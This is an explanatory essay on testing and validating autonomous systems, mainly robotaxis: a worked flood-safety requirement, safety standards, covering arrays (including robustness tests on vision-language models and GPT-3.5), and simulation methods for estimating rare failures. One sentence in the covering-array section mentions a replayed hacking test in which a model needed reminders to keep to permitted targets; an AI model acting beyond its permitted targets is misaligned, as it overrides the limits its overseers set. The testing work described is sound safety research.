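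Withdrawing earlier would mean more false alarms. The November pause came in Thanksgiving week, and Waymo didn't say when it would end. If the cars are as safe as Waymo estimates, every needless pause also puts some passengers into more dangerous cars. No forecast threshold prevents both late withdrawals and needless pauses, so a car has to respond safely even to floods its operator meant it to avoid. ISO's procedure supports this requirement, since Betschinske and colleagues note that its search for hazards is explicitly not limited to the operating domain.

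### An example requirement

*When and How Severely* (2026), a paper on ISO 21448, tested driving software with increasing amounts of sensor noise. A single noise limit was too strict in four of six scenarios, and two kinds of disturbance with the same average error could differ in how often they caused severe failures. The paper therefore sets a separate noise limit for each scenario and also limits how often severe failures may occur. The invented requirement below applies both kinds of limit to floods.

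| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Conditions | Water from any cause covers at least 3 metres of the car's lane and is more than 10 cm deep, or the car cannot tell how deep it is. Speed limits up to 65 mph, day and night, with or without a data link. |
| Domain limit | The company takes cars off flood-prone roads within 10 minutes of the first flash flood alert, of 10 mm of rain in 15 minutes at a nearby gauge, or of two reports of water across a lane within 3 km. |
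| Response | The car stops before the water. It always drives slowly enough to stop, at no more than 3 m/s², within the distance at which it can detect water. |
| Tolerated failure rate | The car enters the water in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters and at most once per billion miles. |
| Fallback | The car turns back or takes another route. If it has not managed this within 60 seconds, it moves to a spot it has checked is dry, leaving a passable lane open, whether or not remote staff have answered. If water reaches the car, it unlocks the doors, tells passengers how to get out and alerts the emergency services. |
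| Evidence | 3,000 independent test encounters without an entry, varied in depth, light, rain and speed; replays of all known incidents; separate tests of the fallback with the data link cut. |
| Monitoring in service | The company records every encounter, the distance at which the car detected the water, and how long before the first flooded lane the domain limit took effect. After any entry, it keeps all its cars off flood-prone roads in wet weather until it has found the cause. |

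The depth limit is conservative. The US National Weather Service warns that about 30 cm of moving water can carry away a small car, and under this requirement the car must stop at a third of that depth.

The response is a matter of physics. A car at 40 mph covers 17.9 metres a second. With one second to react, it needs

17.9 + 17.9² / (2 × 3) ≈ 71 metres

to stop. If it can make out water only 40 metres ahead on a dark, rainy night, it has to keep below about 29 mph. Engineers can test this rule without agreeing on how likely a flood is.

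The failure rate does depend on such an estimate. Suppose the cars meet an impassable lane once per million miles. Then

1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000,000

or one entry per billion miles. If one entry in ten killed somebody, floods would cause one death per 10 billion miles, less than 1% of the US rate for all road deaths. At about 200 million miles a year, Waymo could have one entry every five years. Floodwater caught at least three of its cars in April and May 2026 alone. Even spread over a whole year's driving, that is 15 times the limit.

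The 3,000 tests come from the same 5% calculation as in the braking example. At the assumed rate, the fleet would encounter only about 200 floods a year, so it would need about 15 years to reach 3,000 on the road. Most of the evidence would have to come from test tracks and simulators, and engineers would still have to choose which combinations of water depth, light, rain and speed to stage.

### Looking for gaps

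The easiest way to meet this requirement is to stop at every puddle. The Austin car would have complied if it couldn't judge the water's depth. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on needless stops, perhaps one per 100,000 miles, which would still allow the fleet five or six a day.

The phrase "1 in 1,000 encounters" has a less obvious flaw. A car that mistakes floodwater for wet asphalt records no encounter, so worse detection would make its log look better. The company needs a count of encounters that doesn't depend on the cars' own perception, such as one from road gauges, reports from city crews or a water sensor low on the bodywork.

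Depth is an imperfect measure of danger too. On Oak Street, water came up through the manholes. A missing cover under 8 cm of water could trap a wheel, but the requirement would allow the car to drive on. Adding "or any water that is visibly flowing" would cover most such cases, but the car would stop more often.

The average can also hide a high failure rate in one condition. A car that fails in 1 in 100 encounters at night and never by day meets the overall limit of 1 in 1,000 if a tenth of encounters happen at night. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes how developers can break an overall criterion into a measurable target for each class of scenario. Applying the same limit to each of four classes, such as day and night on fast and slow roads, raises the number of tests from 3,000 to 12,000.

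Finally, every limit so far applies to one car at a time. Fifty cars could each stop correctly at a different flood and together block fifty streets, much as stopped cars blocked streets at dark traffic lights during the power cut. California's 2026 emergency rules set no maximum number of stopped cars. The requirement could set one by allowing no more immobile cars in a city at once than the company's crews there can clear in half an hour.

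The wording "from any cause" passes the test. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood unrelated to weather, such as one from a burst water main, and got no answer. The domain limit might miss such a flood because two of its three alarms depend on rain, but the required response would still apply.

### The same duty in UL 4600, EU law and UN rules

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, states the duty more broadly. Koopman led the drafting of the standard, which requires a safety case with claims and evidence that an independent assessor has to check. It also contains long lists of hazards and pitfalls, and the developer is expected to address each one or explain why it doesn't apply.

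For floods, the top claim might be that cars enter impassable water at most once per billion miles. It would rest on two smaller claims, that cars meet such water once per million miles and fail to stop 1 time in 1,000. UL 4600 also requires indicators that show in service whether the claims still hold. If a wet winter brought ten encounters per million miles instead of one, cars would enter impassable water ten times as often as claimed, even if they were no worse at stopping. Counting encounters would reveal this before the extra accidents did. The 4 April incident should likewise have counted as evidence against a claim that the cars stop for floods.

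Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life, but it sets no numerical thresholds. They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and backup and fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. The article doesn't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval law. The European Commission only has to take Article 15 into account when it writes new rules under that law.

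UN Regulation 157, the existing rule on automated driving, covers cars with a driver who can take over. It gives bad weather as an example of an event that is unknown in advance but should be expected, and that requires the system to hand control back to the driver. An empty robotaxi has nobody to hand control to. In January 2026, a UN working party approved a draft for driverless systems and sent it on for a vote in June. The draft would require a safety case, an audited safety management system, physical tests and reports from service, with a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark. For San Antonio, that benchmark is more informative than "appropriate", because a careful driver stops after noticing that a lane may be impassable, even though plenty of people drive into floods.

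| Text | Who decides how much risk is tolerable | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | The manufacturer, on one of several accepted grounds | Voluntary; the 2022 edition is current but due for revision |
| UL 4600 | The developer, subject to an independent assessment | Voluntary; third edition, 2023 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Whoever interprets "appropriate", mainly through technical standards | Originally due to apply from August 2026; in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products |
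| UN draft on driverless systems | The approval authority, by comparison with a careful driver | Not in force; Regulation 157 took about seven months from its adoption to take effect |

The British Standards Institution lists ISO (2022) as "Current, Under Review", and ISO has listed the standard for revision since October 2025. None of the four texts was legally binding on Waymo in Texas. The company was subject to US recall law, which applies once somebody has found a defect.

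### Process or performance

A company could follow all of these texts carefully and still release a car that drives into floods. They mostly require analyses, arguments and records, and three of the four either let the developer decide how much risk to tolerate or describe it only with a vague adjective. *When and How Severely*, which maps its results to individual clauses of ISO 21448, excludes the level of risk acceptable for release from its scope. Betschinske and colleagues found no broad agreement on how much testing is enough. A critic might reasonably prefer a single test in which each car is driven at 40 mph toward 20 cm of water across a test road and fails if it enters the water.

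The critic is right about hazards in area 2, which covers known hazardous scenarios. That test would be cheap, and it would probably have caught the defect in Waymo's recall. Regulators have little excuse for setting rules only about the paperwork when they already know the hazard.

The case for requiring a process rests on area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios, which only a duty to search for hazards and keep checking after release can address. Nobody can write a pass mark for a scenario that nobody has thought of, and a developer can tune a car to a published test without making it better at floods in general. Nor can a regulator simply demand proof of a low enough accident rate before launch, because, as Betschinske and colleagues point out, the usual calculation requires an unfeasible amount of driving for highly automated cars.

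It also detects repairs that don't work. In November 2026, NHTSA began looking into Waymo cars that had passed stopped school buses. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed a fix. Counting violations before and after the repair would have shown that it hadn't worked, though a test on the day of the repair might not have.

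Regulators could make process requirements much harder to meet with paperwork alone by requiring companies to publish the failure rate they tolerate, the exposure they assume, and the result that would make them withdraw the cars. In its May letter, NHTSA asked Waymo to describe the final remedy, but not to state how often a repaired car might still drive into a flood.

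## Testing combinations of conditions with covering arrays

The flood requirement asks for 3,000 test encounters that vary in depth, light, rain and speed, but someone still has to decide which combinations to stage. Suppose engineers list ten conditions that matter to a robotaxi and divide each into four levels, such as no rain, drizzle, steady rain and downpour. The number of combinations is

4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

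A simulator would need two years to run them all at one minute each, and the company would have to start again with each new version of the software. An eleventh condition would increase the time to eight years.

A covering array is a set of tests in which every pair of values from different conditions appears together at least once. It is much smaller than the set of all possible combinations because one test with ten conditions covers 45 pairs. Stronger arrays cover every group of three, four or more values.

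### Building one by hand

Four conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a storm, dark traffic lights, a lost data link and night, have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. NIST, the US standards institute, publishes an array that covers every pair in five tests. A tester can build it by adding one condition at a time. *Refining the In-Parameter-Order Strategy for Constructing Covering Arrays* (Forbes, Lawrence and colleagues, 2008) describes a faster version of this procedure for computers.

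1. Write down the four combinations of storm and dark lights.
2. Add the data link, and let it fail in tests 2 and 3. Every pairing of the link with the storm and with the lights now appears, so four tests are still enough.
3. Add night to tests 2, 3 and 4. Three pairs are still missing: a storm by day, dark lights by day and a lost link by day. A fifth test can contain all three.

| Test | Storm | Dark lights | Lost link | Night |
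|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 5 | yes | yes | yes | no |

No set of four tests would be enough. Test 5 happens to combine the storm, the dark lights and the lost link that made the imaginary taxi fail, but only by day. A car that can handle all three together by day but not at night would pass every test.

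### How many tests ten conditions need

Any two conditions with four levels each have 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, and each test contains only one of them, so an array that covers all pairs needs at least 16 tests. By the same reasoning, covering triples takes at least 4³ = 64 tests, and covering groups of six takes at least 4⁶ = 4,096. Arrays are usually larger than these minimums because some combinations have to appear in more than one test.

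*On the Structure of Small Strength-2 Covering Arrays* (2019) gives 21 as the exact minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of levels from any two of seven four-level conditions, so ten such conditions need at least 21. A simple construction covers all pairs for ten conditions in 28 tests. It starts with 16 tests that cover every pair among five four-level conditions, then replaces each of the five with a couple of conditions that always share the same level in those tests. This covers every pair drawn from two different couples. Within each couple, only the 12 combinations of unequal levels are missing, and 12 more tests can cover them for all five couples at once.

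Larger groups are harder to cover efficiently. SBA Research, an Austrian institute that catalogues covering arrays, lists 64-test arrays that cover all triples for six four-level conditions, but none that do so for more than six. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) expect a real array to have up to two or three times the minimum number of tests. The array in NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* for ten six-level conditions is near the top of that range, covering all groups of four in 3,713 tests, compared with a minimum of 6⁴ = 1,296. The last column of the table below uses this two-to-three-times estimate for everything except pairs.

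| Groups covered | Number of groups | Simple minimum | Likely number of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 720 | 16 | 21 to 28 |
| Triples | 7,680 | 64 | about 130 to 190 |
| Fours | 53,760 | 256 | about 510 to 770 |
| Sixes | 860,160 | 4,096 | about 8,200 to 12,300 |

A budget of 3,000 tests would thus cover every group of four at least three times, but not every group of six. These estimates may be a little high, because some of the 21,964 arrays in NIST's library are substantially larger than the smallest known equivalents, according to Grömping's *Covering Arrays for Practitioners*.

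Adding conditions requires few extra tests, but adding levels to each condition requires many more. The program that Forbes and colleagues wrote took 0.6 seconds to find 53 tests that cover every pair among 100 four-level conditions. With eight levels instead of four, the minimum number of tests rises from 16 to 64 for pairs and from 4,096 to 262,144 for groups of six.

### How many conditions a software failure needs

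Covering pairs or triples is enough only if failures need no more than two or three conditions. From the late 1990s, NIST researchers checked this against records of real failures. For example, *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) describes a medical device whose software failed when the altitude was set to 0 metres and the flow to less than 2.2 litres per minute. That failure needs two conditions, so any array that covers pairs would include the combination.

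The percentages below are cumulative. The web server figures come from Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009).

| Software | One condition | Two or fewer | Three or fewer | Most needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices (109 recalls) | – | 97% | – | 4 |
| Web server | about 40% | about 70% | almost 90% | no more than 6 |
| NASA scientific data system (329 error reports) | 67% | 93% | 98% | no more than 6 |

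The Mozilla web browser, which the researchers studied together with the server, also had no failure that needed more than six conditions. NIST's *Our Research Program* has since found the same limit in thousands of failure reports. NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. If it holds for a piece of software, an array covering all groups of six conditions is in effect as good as testing every combination. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that the rule does not guarantee finding every defect.

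The records are probably biased in favour of the rule. Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls contained enough information to count the conditions, and a failure that needs eight conditions is more likely to be among the other 233 because it is hard to reproduce. Kuhn and colleagues introduced a smaller bias against the rule by counting a condition as necessary when a browser or server report left it unclear.

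An early test on AI software had mixed results. NASA's Deep Space 1 probe carried a program that planned its operations without human help. Tests of all pairs found over 80% of two kinds of bug in the planning program, but only about half of the bugs in the program's engine and interfaces.

A plausible reason the interaction rule holds in ordinary programs is that few instructions check more than a handful of values. For example, "if the altitude is 0 and the flow is below 2.2" checks two. A neural network instead computes its answer from all of its inputs together, and nothing in that design limits a failure to six conditions. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the rule also holds for learned systems.

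### Measuring what a data set leaves out

Engineers can also measure what share of the possible pairs and triples any set of tests contains, however they were chosen. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes the method. The five robotaxi tests contain all 24 pairs of values, 20 of the 32 triples (62.5%) and 5 of the 16 full combinations (31%). *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats the software's response to the missing combinations as unknown.

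For a learned system, the same calculation can be run on the training data. The 10,000 hours of recorded driving, in which storms, dark lights and lost links are independent, include each condition but most likely no hour with any two. Each of the three pairs of conditions has four combinations of "yes" and "no", and the data would then contain three of them. Coverage of pairs would be 9 out of 12, or 75%. The missing quarter consists of every case in which two conditions occur together, so a developer should ask for the list of missing pairs as well as the percentage.

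Blending several measures into one score makes this worse. *WM-Cov* (2026) scores sets of simulated driving tests by sorting each test into categories, such as the operating domain, the interaction between road users and the type of failure. The score is

coverage = α × (coverage of single categories) + (1 − α) × (coverage of pairs)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. The 10,000 hours include every single value, so with α = 0.5 they would score 87.5%. WM-Cov also counts the outcome of a test among its categories. A car that never fails in one of the listed ways would therefore lower the score, which then depends on the car as well as on the tests.

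NIST and Virginia Tech are developing a tool to measure the coverage of data sets, and NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* argues that existing measures are badly inadequate for autonomous systems. The image-classifier experiments by Uselis and colleagues support measuring pairs in training data, since new pairings helped their models more than extra pictures of old ones. But a pair counts as covered whether it appears once or a thousand times. One hour of storm with dark lights is enough to cover that pair, though a model may learn very little from it. Training data probably need a minimum number of examples per pair, taken from separate storms.

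### What covering arrays missed in vision-language models

*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of the interaction rule on learned systems. Wan and Wang ran every combination in a large grid to check what any smaller set of tests would have missed. They asked four vision-language models 1,500 questions about pictures. They damaged the picture in five ways, such as blur, and the wording of the question in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Each question thus had 20 × 20 = 400 tests with both kinds of damage, 40 with only one kind, and one with none, which gave 2.6 million answers across the four models.

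Three of the models failed in at least one combination on 21% to 29% of the questions they answered correctly in every test with a single kind of damage. The fourth and least accurate model failed on 61% of such questions. Qwen2.5-VL, for example, correctly answered "black" to a question about a colour in an image when the image was slightly blurred, and also when some letters in the question were garbled, but it answered "brown" when both happened.

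An average score would hardly have shown the problem. Fewer than 0.6% of the combined tests failed in the two Qwen models, because a vulnerable question failed in only about seven of its 400 combinations. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests on these models, about 90% failed again, so chance explains little of the result.

They then compared ways of choosing 25 combined tests per question.

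| Choice of 25 tests | Vulnerable questions found (two Qwen models) |
|---|---|
| At random | 43% and 44% |
| Covering array for pairs | 53% and 57% |
| Strongest damage first | 65% and 68% |
| Combinations on which other models had failed | 80% for both |

The covering arrays treated the type and strength of damage as separate conditions, for four in all. If every failure had needed only two particular values, such as blur together with typing errors, the arrays would have found them all. They found little more than half, so most of the remaining failures must have needed three or four particular values at once.

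However, the number of conditions depends on how a tester divides them. A tester could describe the same grid with two conditions of 20 values each, "damage to the picture" and "damage to the question". Every combined failure would then involve two conditions, so the interaction rule would hold perfectly, but covering all pairs would take all 400 tests. A limit of six conditions therefore means little for a learned system until the tester defines what counts as one condition.

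The most successful method works because different models tend to fail on the same inputs. It first requires complete results from the other models, which took 327,000 to 420,000 queries to collect, so it makes sense mainly for a company that tests one version after another and keeps the records. Choosing the strongest damage first needs no records and did better than the arrays, but it is not safe by itself, because 11% to 14% of the Qwen questions that passed all 25 combinations at maximum strength failed at some milder one.

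All four models are small by current standards, and a larger one might have fewer vulnerable questions. *TestifAI* (2026) objects more generally that covering arrays in deep learning produce varied tests but don't predict how conditions will interact. A sensible plan might start with an array that tests every pair, then use the remaining tests for severe combinations and those that earlier versions got wrong.

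### Cutting conditions into levels

Rain, speed and water depth vary continuously, so a tester has to divide them into levels before building an array. Kuhn and colleagues point out that this assumes that if the software works for one value in a level, it works for all of them. In ordinary software, the programmer's thresholds often show where to divide the levels, but a learned model may behave differently at 12 and 14 cm of water for no reason anyone can see in advance.

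One response, described in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025), is to cover combinations of intervals with an array, then draw specific values from each interval, often according to how common they are on real roads. Repeated draws could reveal a failure between 12 and 14 cm, but may still miss one that occurs only within a narrow range.

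Images and text do not come with a list of conditions. *CIT4DNN*, one of the methods in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), uses a second neural network to compress images into a few numbers, divides the range of those numbers into regions, and covers combinations of the regions. This makes the array easy to build, but the regions may not correspond to anything an engineer could name, such as fog. *STELLAR* (2026) instead divides requests to language-model applications into features of wording and meaning, and searches for combinations that make the application fail.

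### When the order matters

An ordinary covering array records which conditions are present but not which came first. In the Cruise crash, the order decided the outcome. Sequence covering arrays deal with this by including every possible order of any three events. For four events, A to D, there are 24 possible sequences, but six are enough:

ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA, DACB

Each sequence contains four ordered triples, and the six together contain all 24 triples exactly once.

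*Evaluating Large Language Model Robustness using Combinatorial Testing* (Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used this array to test GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older language model. The researchers arranged the four possible answers to multiple-choice questions in these six orders, across eight subjects. In marketing, where the model originally answered 88% of the questions correctly, at least one new order changed its choice on 21% of the questions, compared with 98% in algebra. For four of the subjects, the researchers also tried all 23 alternative orders and found that the six had already identified 78% to 100% of the questions on which the model changed its choice.

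Covering every three-event order would not have been enough in the Cruise case. Let A be the loss of tracking, B the impact, C the car starting to move again and D the remote staff connecting. The events happened in the order ABCD, which is not among the six sequences. The nearest is BACD, in which the software loses track of the woman only after the impact and should therefore classify the impact correctly. However, the car can only move again after the impact, which rules out half of the 24 possible sequences, and a tester could run all 12 that remain.

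Sequence arrays also leave out how much time passes between events. When Anthropic replayed one of its hacking tests, a reminder of the permitted targets worked far better immediately before the model's next action than three steps earlier. To test for this, a tester would have to add the delay as another condition with its own levels.

### Unknown answers and unlisted conditions

A covering array supplies the tests but not the correct results, and people may not be able to judge thousands of results themselves. Chandrasekaran and colleagues instead checked only whether the model's choice stayed the same when the options were reordered, since order should not affect it. This check finds real faults without needing the correct answers, but a model that always makes the same mistake passes. For a robotaxi, a safety rule can take the place of the correct answer. The rule "the car does not enter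 the water" applies to every flood test, so nobody has to work out the ideal route for each.

Language models may also respond differently to the same input. Chandrasekaran and colleagues noticed this in their experiment, so the order may not have caused all the changes they counted. Covering arrays normally guarantee only that each group appears at least once, which is enough if the software always responds the same way to the same input. If an AI agent fails in one run out of ten under a certain pair of conditions, a tester needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Running each of the 28 tests for ten conditions 29 times takes 812 runs.

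The hardest problem is a condition that nobody put on the list. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes two aids for making the list. Classification trees divide the operating domain into ever finer branches, and ontologies also record how its elements are related. Both make the list more orderly, but somebody still has to think of each entry. Wan and Wang's results suggest how much a short list can miss. When they kept only three of the five kinds of damage on each side, the remaining tests exposed on average about three-fifths of the vulnerable questions in the Qwen models, yet a tester who had never thought of the omitted kinds would have measured complete coverage.

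A developer also cannot estimate a failure rate from a covering array. A robotaxi that fails 2 of the 28 tests will not necessarily fail on 7% of its journeys, because the array gives a storm with dark lights as much weight as a dry afternoon. The 3,000 flood encounters support a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 only if they resemble the floods that cars meet on the road. Tests chosen to cover every group of four conditions would be better at finding faults, but they could not support that limit.

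## Estimating rare failures by simulation and extrapolation

The direct way to measure how often a system will fail in use is to run it under realistic conditions and count the failures. When failures are rare, this takes too long, so engineers have developed faster methods, most of which use simulation instead of real-world testing.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, a tester can reject, with 95% confidence, every value of p that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The largest value left satisfies

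(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is why 3,000 clean tests support the flood requirement's limit of 1 failure in 1,000.

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a US research organisation, asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate they used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The distance without a death is

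2.996 / (1.09/100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

which matches the figure in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years. At the time, no developer had logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles, according to Fortune (2016). Even without a death, that distance could only show that the rate was below about 230 per 100 million miles.

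Companies can now drive 275 million miles, which would take Waymo about 16 months at its early 2026 pace. But even a fleet twice as safe as human drivers would probably fail to drive that far without a death. It would cause 1.5 deaths on average over that distance and have only a 22% chance of causing none. After one death, the required distance rises to 435 million miles. Companies also change their software often, and miles driven by an old version are weaker evidence about a new one.

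Most of those miles would not test rare combinations. A combination that arises once per 100 million miles would come up about three times. Even if the cars handled it all three times, their failure rate in such encounters could still be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level, since 0.37³ is about 0.05.

### Three billion hours

Demonstrating that a system meets aviation's limit of one catastrophe per billion hours would take 3 billion hours of operation without a catastrophe. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 340,000 years, and a robotaxi fleet running 30,000 hours a day would need 274 years.

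In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli concluded that no statistical method can establish very low failure rates without an impractical amount of testing. They found that this was also true of reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the failures that engineers find and fix during testing.

They also rejected the idea of combining several less reliable programs. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But confirming that joint rate directly would take 30 billion hours of testing without a joint failure, ten times as many as for the original limit. So testing cannot establish the independence that the calculation assumes.

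Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking what a clean record predicts. If a tester starts out considering all failure rates equally plausible and then sees T hours without a failure, the chance of another t clean hours is

T / (T + t)

A system that has run for 10,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 10,000. Its chance of running for a billion more is about 1 in 100,000. Only other evidence, such as a proof or a very simple design, can justify more confidence. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

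Modest levels of reliability can still be worth measuring. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that teams that merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. This is compatible with the older results. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 hours takes 30,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 machines can complete in under two weeks.

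### Making danger common, then correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces the number of trials by making dangerous conditions much more frequent in a simulation than in reality. Each simulated failure then counts for less, in proportion to how much the simulation exaggerated its frequency. With n simulated trips,

estimated crash rate = (1/n) × sum, over the trips that crash, of P(x)/q(x)

Here x is everything that happened around the car on a trip, P(x) is the probability of x in reality, and q(x) is its probability in the simulation. The ratio P(x)/q(x) is the trip's weight.

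The imaginary taxi introduced at the start encounters a storm, dark traffic lights and a lost data link together in 1 hour out of 10,000. Suppose it crashes in 1% of those hours and never otherwise. An engineer simulates 10,000 one-hour trips and includes all three conditions in half of them.

| | Share of real trips | Share of simulated trips | Weight | Simulated crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination present | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.0002 | 50 |
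| Combination absent | 0.9999 | 0.5 | 1.9998 | 0 |

The estimate is

50 × 0.0002 / 10,000 = 1/1,000,000

or one crash per million hours, which is correct. An ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes, 5,000 times as many.

The method is unbiased (right on average) as long as the simulation gives every possible crash some chance of occurring. A single estimate can still be badly wrong if the engineer exaggerates the wrong conditions. Suppose the taxi also crashes once in 100,000 ordinary trips, for a reason nobody suspects, so that the true rate is 11 per million hours. There is a 95% chance that none of the 5,000 ordinary trips in the simulation ends in a crash, and the estimate then stays near 1 per million. If one does, its large weight pushes the estimate to about 200 per million.

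### Training traffic to be dangerous

Real traffic is harder to handle than one combination that is either present or absent, because every nearby driver can do something different at every moment. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues let each simulated car choose among 33 actions every tenth of a second: 31 levels of acceleration or braking, and a lane change to either side.

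The weights for these choices multiply. A 13-second run has 130 steps, so a simulation that made the chosen action 10% too likely at every step would give that run a weight of about 1/240,000. Other runs would get very large weights, and a few of them would dominate the average. Feng and colleagues therefore let most cars behave normally all the time. At critical moments, a neural network sets the probability that the most threatening car makes a dangerous move.

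They trained this network by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. Nearly all moments of driving are uneventful and don't help the network learn about crashes, so they removed those moments from the training data, which in one experiment made up 99.3% of the time steps. A network trained on all the data failed to learn how to cause crashes.

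In simulations of a car on a two-lane motorway, the trained traffic caused crashes about 20,000 times as often as normal traffic. After weighting, the estimated crash rate agreed with the rate in 234 million ordinary simulated runs. The table compares how many tests each method needs to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary tests | Tests with trained traffic | Speed-up |
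|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

In the last two rows, a real Lincoln running the open-source driving software Autoware was tested on closed tracks in Michigan while its computer received the positions of virtual cars around it. These results are the most striking and the hardest to check. Feng and colleagues could verify the motorway simulation by brute force, but repeating a track test 21 million times with a real car is not feasible.

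They also found that the estimates depended on how the network was trained. When it learned from traffic it controlled, it appeared to get better at causing crashes, but the resulting estimates were too low. A developer without an ordinary simulation for comparison might have accepted them.

The study mainly varied the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, two of the six kinds of condition in a standard description of driving scenarios. Feng and colleagues think they could add weather if they had enough data. Until then, the speed-up applies to combinations such as one car cutting in while another blocks the escape route, but not to a storm that knocks out the traffic lights.

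### What followed by 2026

The same group built *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an open-source traffic simulator that can add roadworks, signal changes and bad weather. Each hazardous event has a trigger, a resulting behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a much slower car may fail to brake.

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) used TeraSim to test a newer version of Autoware as an outside examiner might. The software passed 6 of 14 basic tests. It never hit a pedestrian on a crosswalk, but it crashed in 79% of cases where someone crossed elsewhere. In full simulated traffic it crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. The simulation also uncovered a previously unknown fault that made the car stop unexpectedly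 at certain roundabouts, and Autoware's developers fixed it.

Accelerated testing is largely unnecessary for a car that crashes every 330 miles, because a few thousand ordinary simulated miles would reveal the problem. The result is therefore stronger evidence that outsiders can run an accelerated test than that they can measure a good robotaxi's failure rate.

It also differs from the result of the earlier track tests. Estimating a crash rate to within 30% takes about 30 crashes, so the 21 million ordinary tests for the urban track imply only 1.4 crashes per million runs. The two studies used different versions of Autoware and different simulated traffic, so their estimates need not agree. But unless the track runs were extremely short, the estimates differ by a factor of hundreds, so a crash rate means little without a description of the simulation that produced it.

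The simulator chooses which moments to make dangerous by predicting when the car might crash. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, use a model of human driving as a stand-in for the car. This works well if the car has trouble in the same situations as people, but a learned system may also fail where a person would see no danger, as in the example of the unsuspected crashes on ordinary trips. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) addresses this problem by adjusting the simulated traffic to the particular car.

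Liu and colleagues also warn against concentrating on rare cases. They cite a study in which over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a good reason to test ordinary driving, but it does not show that unusual conditions are safe. If unusual conditions made up 1% of driving and 10% of crashes, a mile driven in them would be about 11 times as dangerous as an ordinary mile.

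### Searching for the likeliest failure

An engineer who wants to repair a system may care more about how it fails than how often. Adaptive stress testing searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of an impending collision and tells them to climb or descend.

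The search program controls everything random in the simulation, such as the pilots' turns, and receives a score for each run:

- At each step, it receives the logarithm of the probability of what happened, so unlikely events cost points.
- If the run ends in a near-collision, it receives a fixed bonus.
- If not, it loses points according to how far apart the aircraft stayed.

The penalty for distance lets the program learn from near misses. Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely of the failing runs gets the best score. The program tries many sequences and spends more of its time on those that begin well. It requires no information about the internal workings of ACAS X.

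Such a score favours combinations of mildly unusual events. Suppose an aircraft could be lost to one freak manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in a million, or to three mildly unusual manoeuvres with a probability of 1 in 50 each. If the three are independent, their joint probability is 1 in 125,000, so the search ranks them above the freak manoeuvre.

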